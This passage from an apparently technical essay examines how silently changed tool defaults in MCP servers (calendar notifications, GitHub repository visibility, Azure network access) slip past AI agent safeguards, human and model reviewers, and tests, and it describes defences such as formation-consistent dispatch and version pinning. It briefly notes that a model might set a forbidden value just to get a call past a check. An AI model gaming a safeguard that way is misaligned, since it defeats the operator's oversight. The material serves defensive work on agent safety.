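Progent also has a guarantee about rule updates, but it doesn't cover this case because it depends only on which calls the rules allow. Whenever the model proposes new rules, a solver (a program that settles logical questions exactly) checks whether they would allow any call that the old ones didn't. If so, the update needs approval. Shi and colleagues conclude that the range of actions open to the agent can only shrink unless somebody agrees to widen it. But suppose the Slack tool started copying every direct message to the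 team's main channel by default. The rule `to=alice` would allow the same calls as before, so there would be no update for the solver to check, even though the agent would now be posting the user's email summaries to the whole team.

*ToolContractGate* tests ten checks, including one that compares the side effects a request declares with those the operator has approved. On 45 invented cases, the full set flagged all 35 unsafe ones, while a schema check alone flagged eight. But the side-effect check works only if the request declares a stronger effect than before, and a request to create a draft event would declare the same effect after a silent change. The paper puts changes that leave the declaration the same outside its scope, and none of the 45 cases tests one.

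### Read-only and destructive labels

Along with the arguments, a safeguard can use MCP's labels, which are supposed to describe a tool's effects. A March 2026 blog post lists four true-or-false labels and the default for each if the server's author omits it (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

| Label | What it is about | If omitted |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool only reads | False |
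| `destructiveHint` | Whether it may destroy or overwrite things | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Whether repeating a call has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether it deals with outside systems or people | True |

These defaults are cautious, treating a tool without labels as one that may write, destroy and reach the outside world. But if a safeguard's developer treats a missing `destructiveHint` as false, unlabelled tools will look safer than the standard intends, the same problem as with the missing `notify`.

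The names include the word "hint" because the standard doesn't guarantee that a label describes what the tool does. The standard also requires client software to distrust labels unless they come from a trusted server. *Class ToolAnnotations*, in the Model Context Protocol's C# reference, tells developers never to base decisions about using a tool on labels from an untrusted server.

Using only trusted servers protects against deliberately false labels, but a trusted server's labels can still be out of date. A developer may have labelled a calendar server's `create_event` tool correctly in January. If the underlying service changes its default in June, the label stays the same until the developer learns of the change and publishes a new release.

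A label also applies to the whole tool, so `create_event` has the same labels whether or not a call sends emails. An accurate author would have marked it from the start as a tool that can reach other people, and that label would still be correct after the default changed. Labels can help an operator decide which tools deserve attention, but they can't show that a particular call has started doing something new.

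### People and models who review the call

Many operators have a person approve the agent's riskier calls. For the draft event, the approval screen might show the title, time and guests, and it would look the same before and after the default changed. The screen doesn't show whether draft events send emails, so the manager who clicks "approve" is relying on her experience that they don't. If she has approved forty of them without trouble, that experience is a good reason to approve the next one, until the provider changes the default.

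Relying mainly on human approval can also lead to fatigue, as an AWS security blog post warns. A tired reviewer tends to look for what is unusual, and the draft event looks the same as the last forty they approved.

Some operators use a second language model as the reviewer. It may answer differently when it reads the same call twice, so *g* is no longer strictly a function. The model's answers still don't depend on the new default unless it receives information about that default. If the operator gives it the current tool description, and the description includes the new default, it could well flag the call. GitHub's `create_repository` has such a description, but the descriptions for the Azure network option and DBHub didn't show the new effect.

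A reviewing model may also have learned the old default from its training data. That could be worse than having no information about the default, because the model might confidently state that the call sends no emails.

There seems to be little direct evidence about how reviewers handle changed defaults. Kim and Kang come closest. They studied calls whose default changed while the calls were awaiting approval, but they examined which version carries out a call, not how well anyone reviews it. They observe that a policy that inspects arguments still treats the call as valid after its effect has reversed. The claim about human and model reviewers is an inference from what those reviewers are shown.

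One might object that this reviewer is a poor one, because a good reviewer would ask what the action is for. The manager told the agent to put the meeting on the calendar and not to tell anyone yet, so a reviewer who kept that purpose in mind would not let the call email Dana and Sam.

The reviewer should compare the call with its purpose, but that requires knowing what the call does. A reviewer who believes that a missing `notify` means no emails will conclude that the call fits the manager's wishes. The purpose may even make approval more likely, because "draft" and "don't tell anyone yet" sound cautious. Once the reviewer learns about the new default, the mismatch is obvious without any better judgement about the purpose.

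A careful reviewer, whether a person or a model, can help even without being sure what the default is. Knowing that the manager wants secrecy, the reviewer might notice that the call doesn't mention notifications and ask the agent to set `notify` to `false`. This would prevent the harm even if nobody had detected the change. Judging the purpose therefore has an advantage over a fixed rule, which would do this only if somebody had thought of notifications beforehand.

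It works less well on real tools, because most calls omit many fields. The tool call for the budget review in the first section omitted 19 of the 23 fields in Google's calendar tool. Querying every omission would make the agent very slow, and a reviewer who queried only the worrying ones would have to guess which they were. A request about secrecy points fairly clearly to notifications, but an ordinary request to set up a meeting contains no such clue. And if the tool description doesn't list the field, as with public network access on the older Azure releases, the reviewer may not know to ask about it.

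### What happens to an earlier test result

Suppose the company tested its agent with 1,000 calls to `create_event` before letting it use the calendar. The safeguard was the rule that blocks `notify: true`. The agent wrote `notify: false` in 400 of the calls and left the argument out of the other 600. The safeguard allowed all 1,000, and nobody got an email.

If the calls were a fair and independent sample of what the agent does, and a share *p* of its calls sent unwanted emails, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 would be (1 − p)^1000. That falls below 5% once *p* is more than about 0.3%. The company could therefore report, with the usual 95% confidence, that fewer than three calls in a thousand would email anyone.

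Then the default changes. The agent and the safeguard behave exactly as before, but all 600 calls that omit `notify` now send emails.

| Where the 1,000 calls go | Emails from the 600 without `notify` | Emails from the 400 with `notify: false` | Share of calls that email guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real service, old default | None | None | 0% |
| Real service, new default | All 600 | None | 60% |
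| Simulated service, old default | None | None | 0% |

The true rate is now 60%, about two hundred times the limit the company calculated. The calculation was correct for the service as it worked before the change.

Running the test again should reveal the problem if the calls go to the real service. But teams often test against a simulated service to avoid sending hundreds of real emails. The simulation copies what the real service did when the simulation was written, including the default `notify: false`, so it still reports no emails after the change. A bigger test would only add to the company's false confidence, because 10,000 clean calls would lower the calculated limit to about 0.03% for the simulation, not for the real service.

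Monitoring the safeguard's decisions wouldn't reveal the change either. AgentCore has a mode that logs each decision without enforcing it, so teams can test policies on real traffic. For the draft events, the log would show the same decisions before and after the change, and the number of blocked calls would stay the same.

The old result still holds for the 400 calls that set `notify: false`, which send no emails unless the provider has changed what `false` means. If the company kept the arguments of its test calls, it can search for the ones that omit `notify` and learn within minutes that 600 are affected. It can also search the agent's real calls to find which guests may have received an email they shouldn't have. If it kept only the summary, "1,000 calls, no notifications", it can't tell which calls are still safe and has to test them all again.

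## Calls approved under one version and carried out by another

An approval can go out of date because the server may change after an agent writes a call and before the server carries it out. Suppose an agent reads the tool description from release 1.4 of GitHub's MCP server, which creates a private repository when `private` is omitted. The agent asks for a repository called `client-migration` and omits `private`. Its software holds the call until a manager approves it. Meanwhile, an administrator rolls the server back to release 1.3 to avoid an unrelated bug. The manager then approves the call, and the server creates a public repository, which is the default in release 1.3.

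The server can't detect the mismatch, because an MCP call doesn't identify the release it was written for. Adapted to this example, the sample call that Model Context Protocol (2026) published with the standard's July revision looks like this, apart from some routine fields:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_repository",
    "arguments": { "name": "client-migration" },
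    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": { "name": "my-app", "version": "1.0" }
    }
  }
}
```

Version 1.0 refers to the agent's own software, and a separate header gives the protocol version. API Evangelist, a site about API practice, points out that an ordinary program can specify version 1 of an API in the address it calls, whereas an agent has only the tool's name.

Kim and Kang call the resulting failure schema-epoch drift. They define a schema epoch as a tool description together with the code behind it and the settings that affect security. Drift happens when a call written under one epoch runs under another in which the same arguments have a different security effect. In the notation used so far, the manager approved E_v(a) and the service carried out E_w(a).

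The epoch can change even if the tool's description doesn't. Kim and Kang had a small model request a list of tasks from OpenClaw, a program for running agents, while it was connected to an empty session. Before the call ran, the connection dropped and came back to a different session, which contained one task. In all three runs, the call returned that task, although the model had made the call for the empty session.

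### How long a call can wait

According to Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a request for input from an MCP server in the middle of a call is usually answered within minutes, but an approval step in a long-running business process can wait for months or years. In one example, the software pauses a call to GitHub's MCP server, stores its method and arguments, and carries it out once somebody approves. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, which documents a similar product, describes waits of "hours, days or indefinitely".

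Several releases can appear while a call waits for approval. In August 2025, the Azure MCP server's schedule had releases every Tuesday and Thursday, so a call written on Monday and approved on Friday would span two of them. Most releases change nothing that matters to a particular call, so the risk for any one approval is probably small. The overall risk grows with the length of the wait and the number of calls waiting.

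The operator can't always postpone the update until the queue is empty. According to GitHub's practical guide to its MCP server, people who run the server on their own machines upgrade it themselves, but GitHub updates the hosted version automatically (GitHub, 2025).

A mismatch can also occur when no approval is required. Large services run several copies of a server and usually update them one after another. The July revision removed sessions from MCP, so any request can go to any copy. One copy may therefore supply the tool description, and another on a different release may handle the call a second later. The revision also lets clients keep a list of tools for a period the server sets, so the model may be working from an older description.

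Many MCP servers still support only the older, session-based protocol. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, contacted 1,000 servers from the public registry on November 24 and found this was true of 400 (73%) of the 549 whose protocol they could observe. A service can use a session to keep sending a client to the same running copy, but not every service does, and the session doesn't help once that copy is gone.

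Many people approve a tool once and let the agent use it from then on, and these standing approvals last the longest. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight pieces of MCP software, partly by connecting them to a server that changed its file-reading tool in the middle of a session. The tool lost a safety restriction and gained a `webhookUrl` argument, but kept its name and description. None of the six whose behaviour they could determine prompted users for a new approval after a change like this. VS Code, a widely used code editor, identifies a tool by its name, so an old approval still applies to the changed tool. The old approval would presumably also apply if a default changed and the name stayed the same.

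### The experiments on GitHub's server

Kim and Kang ran unmodified releases of GitHub's server on their own machines, with fake credentials and a recorder in place of GitHub's real service. The recorder captured the requests each release would have sent to GitHub, and no repositories were created. On release 1.3.0, a call written for release 1.4.0 that gave only a repository name produced a request for a public repository, while a call that also set `private: true` produced a request for a private one.

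They also tested whether a commercial agent product would hold a call across an update. They built a simple tool with an optional recipient and two local listeners, one for each possible recipient. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read a tool description that said calls without a recipient would go to the first listener, and wrote a call with no arguments. While Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, waited for permission, the server changed the default to the second listener and sent a notice that its list of tools had changed. Codex kept the call as the model had written it. All 12 held calls, across four ways of making the update, went to the second listener.

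In six comparison runs, where the tool stayed the same or changed compatibly, the call reached the first listener as intended. In two more runs with a strict check, the call stopped without any effect. MCP's change notification alone made no difference to the 12 held calls, so operators shouldn't rely on it to protect a call that is already waiting.

Another experiment imitated a half-finished update. Two copies of release 1.3 and two of release 1.4 ran behind HAProxy, a program that distributes requests without looking at their contents. When a call written from the 1.4 description reached a 1.3 copy without `private`, that copy treated it as a request for a public repository. If the requests spread evenly, about half of such calls would reach a 1.3 copy. Keeping each client on one copy removed the mismatch. Writing `private: true` kept the repository private even when the versions didn't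 match.

The last setup is the closest to the administrator's story. IBM's ContextForge program stored a list of tools, including the 1.4 description, and passed calls to four copies of the server at a fixed address on Kubernetes. After the model wrote its call but before anyone released it, an ordinary Kubernetes update replaced all four copies with release 1.3. Every held call then requested a public repository, while calls in runs without the rollback requested a private one.

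These experiments show that the failure can happen with real releases and ordinary equipment. They give little indication of how often it happens, because Kim and Kang timed each change to fall between approval and execution. The GitHub cases also require a rollback to an older release, since GitHub's new default is the safer one. Rollbacks are routine when a release turns out to be faulty, but I know of no count of held calls that were approved before a rollback and carried out after it.

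An attacker who controls where requests go could also cause the mismatch deliberately, even if they can't forge a call or an approval. They could take the version 1.4 copies out of service while a call is waiting, leaving only version 1.3 to receive it.

### Formation-consistent dispatch

Kim and Kang propose a remedy they call formation-consistent dispatch. "Formation" is the moment the model writes the call, and "dispatch" is sending it to a handler. The remedy would fix, at formation, which releases may carry out the call.

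When the model writes the `client-migration` call, the agent's software first saves the tool description the model read and a signed credential that identifies release 1.4. The software later attaches the credential to the call in a part of the message that the model never sees or writes. In tests with 100 prompts and 19 GitHub tools, the credential hardly affected the models' behaviour. Three models produced 64, 65 and 74 acceptable calls with it, and 63, 64 and 74 without it.

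Having software keep this record, rather than the model, can prevent unsafe changes. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) studied agents that act on data that has changed since they read it. One safeguard compared the data's current version number with the number the model had copied into its request. Some models copied the number unreliably (Phi-4-mini wrote a different number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its requests), and the safeguard let through unsafe changes in 4.9% of decisions. When the software kept the number itself, the same requests led to no unsafe changes.

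The record also limits what the call may do. In the example, the call may create one repository, `client-migration`, on the user's GitHub account, with visibility no wider than private. These limits come from the call and from whatever the manager approved.

Next, the system determines what another release would do with the same call. A program reads that release's source code and summarizes its effects, using a "profile" that a person has written and reviewed for that tool. For GitHub's tool, the program finds the line that reads `private`, notes the default, and follows the value to the request for a new repository. In the resulting summary, the caller's value applies if there is one; otherwise, the value is `true` in release 1.4 and `false` in release 1.3. A second process repeats the analysis, and the two results have to match.

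While the call is being formed, the system applies the summary to its actual arguments. If every effect falls within the limits, it adds that release to the record as a permitted successor. With E_w(a) as the set of security effects that release *w* would have, S_w(a) as the set in the summary and C as the set of permitted effects, the condition is

E_w(a) ⊆ S_w(a) ⊆ C

The program checks the second part, but it relies on the people who reviewed the profile for the first part, that the summary leaves nothing out. Release 1.3 can't become a successor for the `client-migration` call without `private`, because the release's summary for that call includes a public repository, which C does not include. It can become a successor if the same call sets `private: true`.

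Release 1.4 still has priority when the manager approves the call. Its successor may take over only after the operator has retired 1.4 and 1.4's unfinished calls have cleared. Otherwise, a call that timed out on 1.4 but actually succeeded might run again on the successor.

Finally, a check just before the call takes effect confirms that the program about to act is the release named in the record and has the expected configuration. In one test, Kim and Kang let the route change after the system had accepted a call. A simpler fallback without this check ran the wrong release in all 20 trials, while the full system stopped all 20 calls.

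### Six held calls under four policies

Kim and Kang compared this method with simpler policies. They used two calls written and approved under release 1.4.0, one with `private: true` and one without `private`, and repeated each three times. They then retired 1.4.0, leaving only 1.3.0 available.

| Policy for held calls | Three calls with `private: true` | Three calls without `private` | Requests for a public repository |
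|---|---|---|---|
| Exact pinning (only the original release may act) | Stopped | Stopped | 0 |
| Block release 1.3 for all held calls | Stopped | Stopped | 0 |
| Allow release 1.3 for all held calls | Ran | Ran | 3 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | Ran | Stopped | 0 |

The repetitions confirm that the system works consistently, but the table compares only two calls. Its main finding is that exact pinning was as safe as the new method but required six new approvals instead of three. A company with a handful of held calls could easily handle the extra approvals, but one with thousands would be asking people to approve the same harmless actions again, and reviewer fatigue is itself a risk.

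Zheng and colleagues found a similar trade-off on a larger scale when the data changed and the code stayed the same. They ran sixteen kinds of operation on a real database, such as restarting a job or granting a role, and altered the data just before each write. In 1,600 cases where the alteration was harmless, checking the version number blocked 80% of the writes, while checking the safety conditions blocked none. Neither check allowed an unsafe write under the conditions the researchers had listed. But when they added five hazards that weren't on the list, the safety-condition check missed all five. Formation-consistent dispatch has the same weakness, because its limits cover only the effects somebody thought to include.

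An operator can also avoid the choice by keeping the old release running until its held calls have finished. Temporal does this for its customers' pinned processes, which stay on the version where they started, according to its *Worker Versioning*. Temporal's *Roll out and pin Workflows* explains that long-running processes can prevent the operator from retiring old versions. That matters if the old version has a security flaw. The outside services that a pinned process calls may also still change before it finishes.

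### Whether a later release may inherit an approval

The method's strictest rule is that nobody can add a successor after the model has written the call. Kim and Kang tested this with releases 1.4.0 and 1.5.0. When the record already named 1.5.0 as the successor, that release carried out the held call in all three trials after 1.4.0 had retired. When the system certified 1.5.0 as safe only after the call was written, the held call was refused in all three trials, although a newly written call ran without trouble.

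That looks excessive if the manager only cares that the repository is private. Release 1.5.0 was safe for the call no matter which day the certificate arrived. If an urgent security fix came out while a call was held, the rule would also keep the call from running on the fixed version unless someone approved the call again.

Kim and Kang defend the rule for companies whose approval covers both the program and its effect. A bank, for example, may have checked which release handles its credentials, and wouldn't want another team's later decision to extend an old approval to new code. They accept that a company could instead decide in advance to trust any release whose effects stay within the limits. For most agents that create repositories or send invitations, this looser policy seems reasonable if the list of limits is good.

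### Results on 32 releases

The method would be impractical if someone had to write a new profile for every release. Kim and Kang wrote four profiles, one each for the GitHub, Azure, DBHub and Reference Git tools, and applied them to 32 official releases. The analysis handled 29 automatically and passed three to a person, all DBHub releases in which the developers had moved the relevant code to other files, so the profile no longer matched it.

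The summary matched for all 29 releases. The researchers checked 13 against what the release did when they ran it, and the other 16 against a separately written analysis of the source code. They had fixed the GitHub and Azure profiles before looking at the code of those 16 releases, so they are unlikely to have tailored the profiles to fit.

The rate of 29 in 32 can't be used to predict results for other tools, because the releases came from just before and after four known changes, and many contained the same relevant code. Each profile follows only one path through one tool. GitHub's server has dozens of tools, and somebody would have to write and review a profile for each one worth protecting.

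Failing safely matters more than a high rate, and the results are encouraging. The analysis stopped when it no longer recognised DBHub's code. In another test, the researchers inserted new file, network and process operations into code covered by the profiles, and the system rejected all 12 versions. It accepted four versions in which they had changed only comments.

### The cost in time

On a single machine, attaching and checking the record added about 0.03 milliseconds to a call, and the final check added about 0.3 milliseconds. Across several machines in Amazon's cloud, the whole process added a median of about 10 milliseconds when calls arrived one at a time. With 32 calls at once, the system completed 62.7% as many calls per second as an unprotected one.

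A ten-millisecond delay is negligible when a model takes seconds to write a call and a manager may take days to approve it. The loss of throughput could matter to a company that runs a very busy shared server. The system's dependence on a central register of releases is a bigger practical concern. If the register goes down, calls stop, which is safe but causes an outage for every agent that relies on it.

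### What a customer of a hosted service lacks

Formation-consistent dispatch requires the source code of each release, a reviewed profile for each tool, and control over the route to the handler. A company that runs its own copy of GitHub's server can have all three. A customer of the hosted version can read the public source code, but can't choose which release receives a call or add a check before the call takes effect. A customer of a closed service, such as a payments API, can't read the source code either.

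Even a company that runs its own server controls only part of how a call is carried out. The GitHub profile ends at the request the MCP server sends, so a change in how GitHub's main service handles that request would go unnoticed. Kim and Kang require operators to list every setting, feature flag and outside service that could affect a tool's security, and to register a new epoch when one of them changes, but operators get no warning when something they left off the list changes.

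A tool's behaviour can change even when its server's version number doesn't. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent the same test calls to 59 tools on 16 published MCP servers over eleven weeks. They kept each server's version fixed and ignored details that normally vary, such as timestamps. Seven tools still began to give different responses, three of them after the researchers had reinstalled the same version. A different response doesn't necessarily mean a harmful effect.

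A provider can apply the method much more easily than its customers can, because it has the code and chooses the route. It could offer the simplest form without writing any profiles. Each tool description would include a release identifier, the client would send it back with the call, and the provider would refuse the call if the release had changed. In the GitHub experiment, exact pinning of this kind prevented all three requests for public repositories. Client software would also have to support the identifier, since MCP doesn't currently require one.

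### Asking the model for explicit values

A customer without that control can still instruct the agent to write out every important value. When Kim and Kang tested this as a comparison, the models used safe explicit arguments, but nine of the 16 completed calls still reached a different release from the one described to the model. Telling the model to reread the tool description didn't help either. In eight trials, the agent's software never requested a fresh list of tools from the server.

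The nine calls had a common cause. On GitHub's server, an explicit `private: true` creates a private repository whichever release receives the call, so the instruction is worth including and takes little effort. An explicit value wouldn't help if its meaning changed while the call was waiting, as with the gift card amount that switched from cents to dollars.

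## Checks before the call is sent

An instruction to write out important values works only if the model follows it. An operator can enforce it with software that refuses any call missing those values. The operator can also have software fill in missing values before a safeguard judges the call, pin the version of the service that the call uses, or compare each new tool description with the previous one. These measures all act before the call takes effect, which matters most for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email.

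### Refusing calls that omit consequential values

This check needs a list, for each tool, of the fields that determine who hears about an action, who can see the result, what it costs and what it removes. For the services in the earlier sections, the list might include these:

| Action | Value the agent must write | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Create an event with Google's calendar tool | `notificationLevel`, `visibility` | Who gets an email, and who can read the details |
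| Create a GitHub repository | `private` | Who can see the code |
| Create a Stripe subscription | `billing_mode` | How Stripe calculates later credits and charges |
| Delete a Kubernetes Deployment | `propagationPolicy` | Whether the running Pods go too |
| Create a Redis store on Azure | `public-network-access` | Whether the store is open to the internet |

If a call to `create_repository` omits `private`, the safeguard rejects it and returns an error that names the missing field. The model then retries with a value for that field. The safeguard doesn't depend on the current default, so it protects against a changed default even if nobody has noticed the change. Kim and Kang's tests support this for GitHub, where `private: true` gave the same result on both releases.

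The rule should also limit which values the agent may choose. A model that receives the error "`notify` is missing" may write `true` just to get the call through. Where the safe value is obvious, the operator's software can insert it. For example, it can add `private: true` to every call that omits the field and ask a person to approve any `false`. This saves a second attempt, which 600 of the 1,000 calendar calls in the earlier example would have needed. But the inserted value becomes the operator's default, and it can go out of date like the sales tax rate in the Visual Basic program. The rule must also count `null` as missing, since some services treat the two alike.

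The check fails for a field that doesn't exist yet, because nobody can put it on the list. It also fails for a field that the tool doesn't expose. Before Microsoft added the network option to its Azure server, a rule that required `public-network-access` would have blocked every attempt to create a Redis store unless the agent added the undeclared argument. The rule would then have allowed the call, but the value would have had no effect.

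A service can also ignore a value on purpose. Google's *Field behavior documentation*, another of the company's API design rules, lets a provider mark a field as "output only", meaning it belongs in responses. If a caller sends a value for such a field, the service must discard it without returning an error. If a calendar provider decided that only administrators could set an event's visibility, it might mark `visibility` as output only. The agent's calls would still contain `visibility: private` and so pass the safeguard, but the service would discard the value. Google counts this change as incompatible with existing callers, so it shouldn't occur within a major version of an API that follows the guidance.

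Making these fields required is awkward in Google's systems when the field is true-or-false. Google explains that a required field must have a non-empty value and that `false` usually counts as empty, so a required true-or-false field must always be `true`. To make callers choose whether to send emails, a provider would need a field with named options, such as `ALL` and `NONE`. The operator's safeguard avoids this problem if it reads the JSON arguments, where `false` is distinct from a missing field, although a later layer may still lose the distinction.

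Nor does the rule help when a value changes its meaning, as with the gift card amount.

### Completing the request before judging it

Instead of refusing an incomplete call, the operator's software can build the completed request itself and apply the safeguard to that. It needs a current specification that declares the defaults. In outline, the program looks like this:

```
check(tool, args):
    spec = current description of tool
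    completed = copy of args
    for each field in spec:
        if field is missing from completed:
            if spec declares a default for field:
                completed[field] = that default
            else if field is on the tool's consequential list:
                return HOLD, "no known value for " + field
    if policy(tool, completed) is not ALLOW:
        return BLOCK
    send(tool, completed)
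```

For the draft event about the Leeds office, the rule is "block if `notify` is true". As long as the description gives the default as `false`, the program adds `notify: false` and the rule allows the call. Once the provider publishes `true` as the default, the program adds `notify: true` to the same call, and the unedited rule blocks it.

In the earlier notation, an ordinary safeguard computes g(a), while this one computes g(a + P), where *P* is the set of published defaults. It makes the same decision as it would on the real completed request if *P* agrees with the service's actual defaults *D* for every field the policy reads.

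Completing the request can also reveal a new optional field, because the program adds the field and its default as soon as they appear in the description. The policy won't flag the field if it has no rule that covers it. To prevent this, a general rule can hold any call whose completed request contains a field the operator hasn't reviewed. This would stop some harmless calls after each release, but only until somebody reviews the new field.

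The last line of the pseudocode sends the completed request, not the agent's original call. This makes a difference when the description is out of date. Suppose the service now sends emails by default:

| Default in the description | What the program sends | Result for the draft event |
|---|---|---|
| `true` (current) | Nothing, because the rule blocks the call | No emails |
| `false` (stale) | The original call, without `notify` | Dana and Sam get emails |
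| `false` (stale) | The completed request, with `notify: false` | No emails |

When the program sends the completed request, the service acts on the values the safeguard judged, provided it honours values set in the request. In Kim and Kang's rollback experiment, a program that filled in `private: true` from the stored description and sent that value would have created private repositories.

Sending every field explicitly has risks too, because some services treat an explicit value differently from a missing one, even if the value equals the default. Other defaults depend on the rest of the call. For example, `useDefaultReminders` in Google's calendar tool defaults to true only when the call lists no reminders. A cautious version of this check would add only the fields listed as consequential.

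The Kubernetes API server fills in the defaults for a new object before running its admission rules, which can change or reject the object. For instance, a Pod's `restartPolicy` is `Always` unless the caller sets it. An admission rule that rejects `Always` also rejects a Pod whose author left the field out, because the server has already filled it in. The defaults come from the server's own code, so the rules can't be applied to values from an outdated copy of the defaults.

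Even Kubernetes doesn't cover everything this way. A deletion request carries options instead of a new object, and the server seems to choose a value for a missing `propagationPolicy` only when it carries out the deletion. An admission rule meant to protect running Pods would therefore have to require an explicit value.

Outside the service, the usual difficulty is that the specification gives no default, as with the visibility and time zone of the budget review. If the field is on the list, the pseudocode holds the call, and the operator can then look up the setting or ask the agent for a value.

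The program must also use the specification for the layer that receives the call. A team that used the Calendar API's reference to fill in omitted parameters in calls to Google's calendar MCP server would be wrong about whether those calls send emails, because the server and the API have different defaults.

### Pinning the version

Stripe's customers can choose an API version with a header, a line of information that travels with the request but isn't one of its arguments. This request creates a subscription:

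```
curl https://api.stripe.com/v1/subscriptions \
  -u "$STRIPE_KEY:" \
  -H "Stripe-Version: 2025-06-30.basil" \
  -d customer=cus_123 \
  -d "items[0][price]=price_123"
```

The request omits `billing_mode`, so the subscription gets that version's default, classic mode. If the header were set to `2025-09-30.clover`, the same arguments would create a flexible subscription. Without the header, Stripe would use the account's default version, although its recent libraries add their own version.

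Pinning an API version works only if the provider keeps old versions running and releases every change in behaviour as a new version. It then prevents changes to both defaults and field meanings, without anyone having to list the important fields. Pinning is the best of the four protections against a changed meaning, because explicit values can't prevent one and a completed request looks the same before and after the change.

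According to Stripe, the API version determines how a customer calls the API, what functionality is available and how responses are structured. Other things can still change for a caller pinned to one version. Under Stripe's 2022 policy, for example, the caller could encounter a new optional field that its version didn't originally have. The effect of a call can also depend on data stored in the account. A flexible subscription, for instance, should stay flexible even when updated through an old API version.

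Agents also act on events, the messages Stripe sends to a customer's server when, for example, a payment fails. Each destination for full events has its own version setting, `snapshot_api_version`, independent of the version in the customer's library. An agent can therefore send calls under one version and read events under another. Stripe also has "thin" events, whose contents are unversioned.

Upgrading the event version can make an agent act twice on the same event. A customer can set a destination's version only when creating it, so Stripe recommends creating and testing a new destination before deleting the old one. While both are active, Stripe delivers each event to both. An agent that issues a credit whenever it receives a certain event would issue two credits, unless its software recognises the duplicate.

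An agent that works through an MCP server usually can't add a header itself, so its operator has to pin the server's release, and the server's author has to pin the API version it uses. If either is unpinned, the default can change. Some providers also change behaviour in every version at once, as Google did when it limited each Drive file to one folder. *ProbeID*'s tests also suggest that pinning a package doesn't guarantee constant behaviour.

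Pinning a version also keeps its bad behaviour, such as the public default on GitHub's older release or DBHub's faulty read-only mode. When an update includes a security fix, the operator has to weigh the risk of new behaviour against the known risk of the old.

Some providers retire old API versions. Stripe's upgrade guide gives no end date for its old versions, but Microsoft planned to make requests under its older Redis API versions fail. An operator can at least see such a failure. A provider could instead accept the old version number but process the request under the oldest version it still supports. A changed default could then take effect without any error, even though the agent's call was the same as before. An operator should find out which of these the provider does before relying on a pinned version. If the response states which version the service used, the operator's software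 can compare it with the version requested and stop further calls when they differ.

Stripe recommends testing a new API version before committing to it, which a team can do one request at a time by changing the version header in a test environment. A team that waits until its version expires and is forced to upgrade has to check more changes at once, with less time to do so.

### How comparison tools grade a changed default

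A program can help someone decide whether to accept a new API version by comparing its specification with the old one. This check requires both specifications, and they must declare their defaults. API Evangelist's *What counts as a breaking change?* counts a changed default as a breaking change and recommends comparing specifications to find breaking changes. Comparison tools rate the severity of a changed default differently.

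GraphQL is a language for API requests in which the provider publishes a schema of every field and argument. GraphQL.js' *Schema Evolution* documents functions in a JavaScript library for GraphQL that compare schemas and sort the changes into breaking, dangerous and safe. The dangerous category includes changed defaults and new optional arguments or input fields. According to the documentation, such changes may be safe for many clients but deserve review because some clients can observe them.

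That grade is sensible, but its effect depends on how a team uses it. In the sample build check from GraphQL.js, a breaking change fails the build, while a dangerous one only prints a line. If a provider changed the default for `notify` from `false` to `true`, the build would succeed and print `ARG_DEFAULT_VALUE_CHANGE` somewhere in its output.

GraphQL calls that change data often take one argument, an "input object", with all the details in its fields. The tool's code for release 17.0.1 on unpkg lists six types of dangerous change, including a changed default for an argument but not a changed default for a field inside an input object. The tool may therefore be most likely to miss changed defaults in the calls that create, publish and charge.

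Apollo GraphQL's *Schema Checks Reference* describes a more precise check for providers who use Apollo's platform. The check examines the operations that clients sent during a chosen period. When an argument's default changes, it marks as "potentially affected" only the operations that omit the argument and so, in effect, rely on the default. The check then fails until someone fixes the problem or marks the change as safe.

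Apollo's standard check has the same gap for fields inside an input object. An enhanced check closes it by recording whether each field was null, empty or filled in, without storing its value. But the enhanced check turns off if any traffic in the period came through an older part of the platform. A check that covers a week could also miss an agent that runs once a month. And teams can choose a setting that ignores changed defaults.

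Apollo GraphQL is much less strict about new optional inputs. It lists them among the changes that "never affect the behavior of any existing clients", but the Azure network option is a counterexample. The Guild (2025), which makes a rival platform called Hive, went further and began to treat a new input field as non-breaking if the field has a default. It reasoned that clients needn't send anything because the service supplies the default automatically. The old call does remain valid, but the default's value determines what the call now does.

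swagger-spec-compatibility's *[REQ-E001]* warns providers that adding a required field makes old requests fail, and suggests an optional field with a default instead. The tool's advice is good for a page size, but it makes the change silent. If the field decides whether customers get an email and the default is to send one, old requests will send emails instead of failing.

### oasdiff and other OpenAPI tools

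oasdiff is a widely used program for comparing OpenAPI descriptions of APIs. Its code reference, pkg.go.dev's *checker* (2026), lists separate rules for changing, adding and removing a default, and others for adding an optional parameter or property. The program grades changes as ERR (a definite break), WARN (a possible break) or INFO (harmless), according to Tessl's usage guide, *openapi-contract-diff*.

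Whether anyone sees a result depends on its grade. oasdiff's ordinary compatibility check runs only the WARN and ERR rules, according to pkg.go.dev. Tessl suggests failing a build only on ERR in most projects, and also on WARN in stricter ones such as financial APIs. CodeRabbit, a code review service that runs oasdiff, ignores anything below WARN by default.

Teams can override oasdiff's built-in severity levels with a file. An operator who uses oasdiff to protect an agent should run `oasdiff checks`, which prints the active rules, and raise the rules for defaults and new optional inputs to ERR. pb33f's *Configuring breaking changes* describes a similar file for another tool, in which a team sets whether adding, modifying or removing each property counts as breaking. The team can also count an edited description as breaking, which is useful when a provider states the default only in words.

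Another comparison tool, oastools, grades a changed default as a warning and a new optional field as informational. A team that reviewed only the tool's warnings would see GitHub's change to `private` but not Azure's new network option.

A tool can also flag a new optional field for an unrelated reason, which is that some callers may already send a field with that name. In Bitbucket's *Adding non-required property is considered a breaking change*, a user complains about such a result, and Ben Sayers explains it with a request that already contained `"newProperty": 123`. The old schema accepted any value under that name, but the new one accepts only text, so the request would now fail. An agent can send a field before it exists, since a model may invent a plausible argument that the service ignores until a later release gives it an effect. The explanation doesn't apply to callers who leave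 the new field out, who are far more common.

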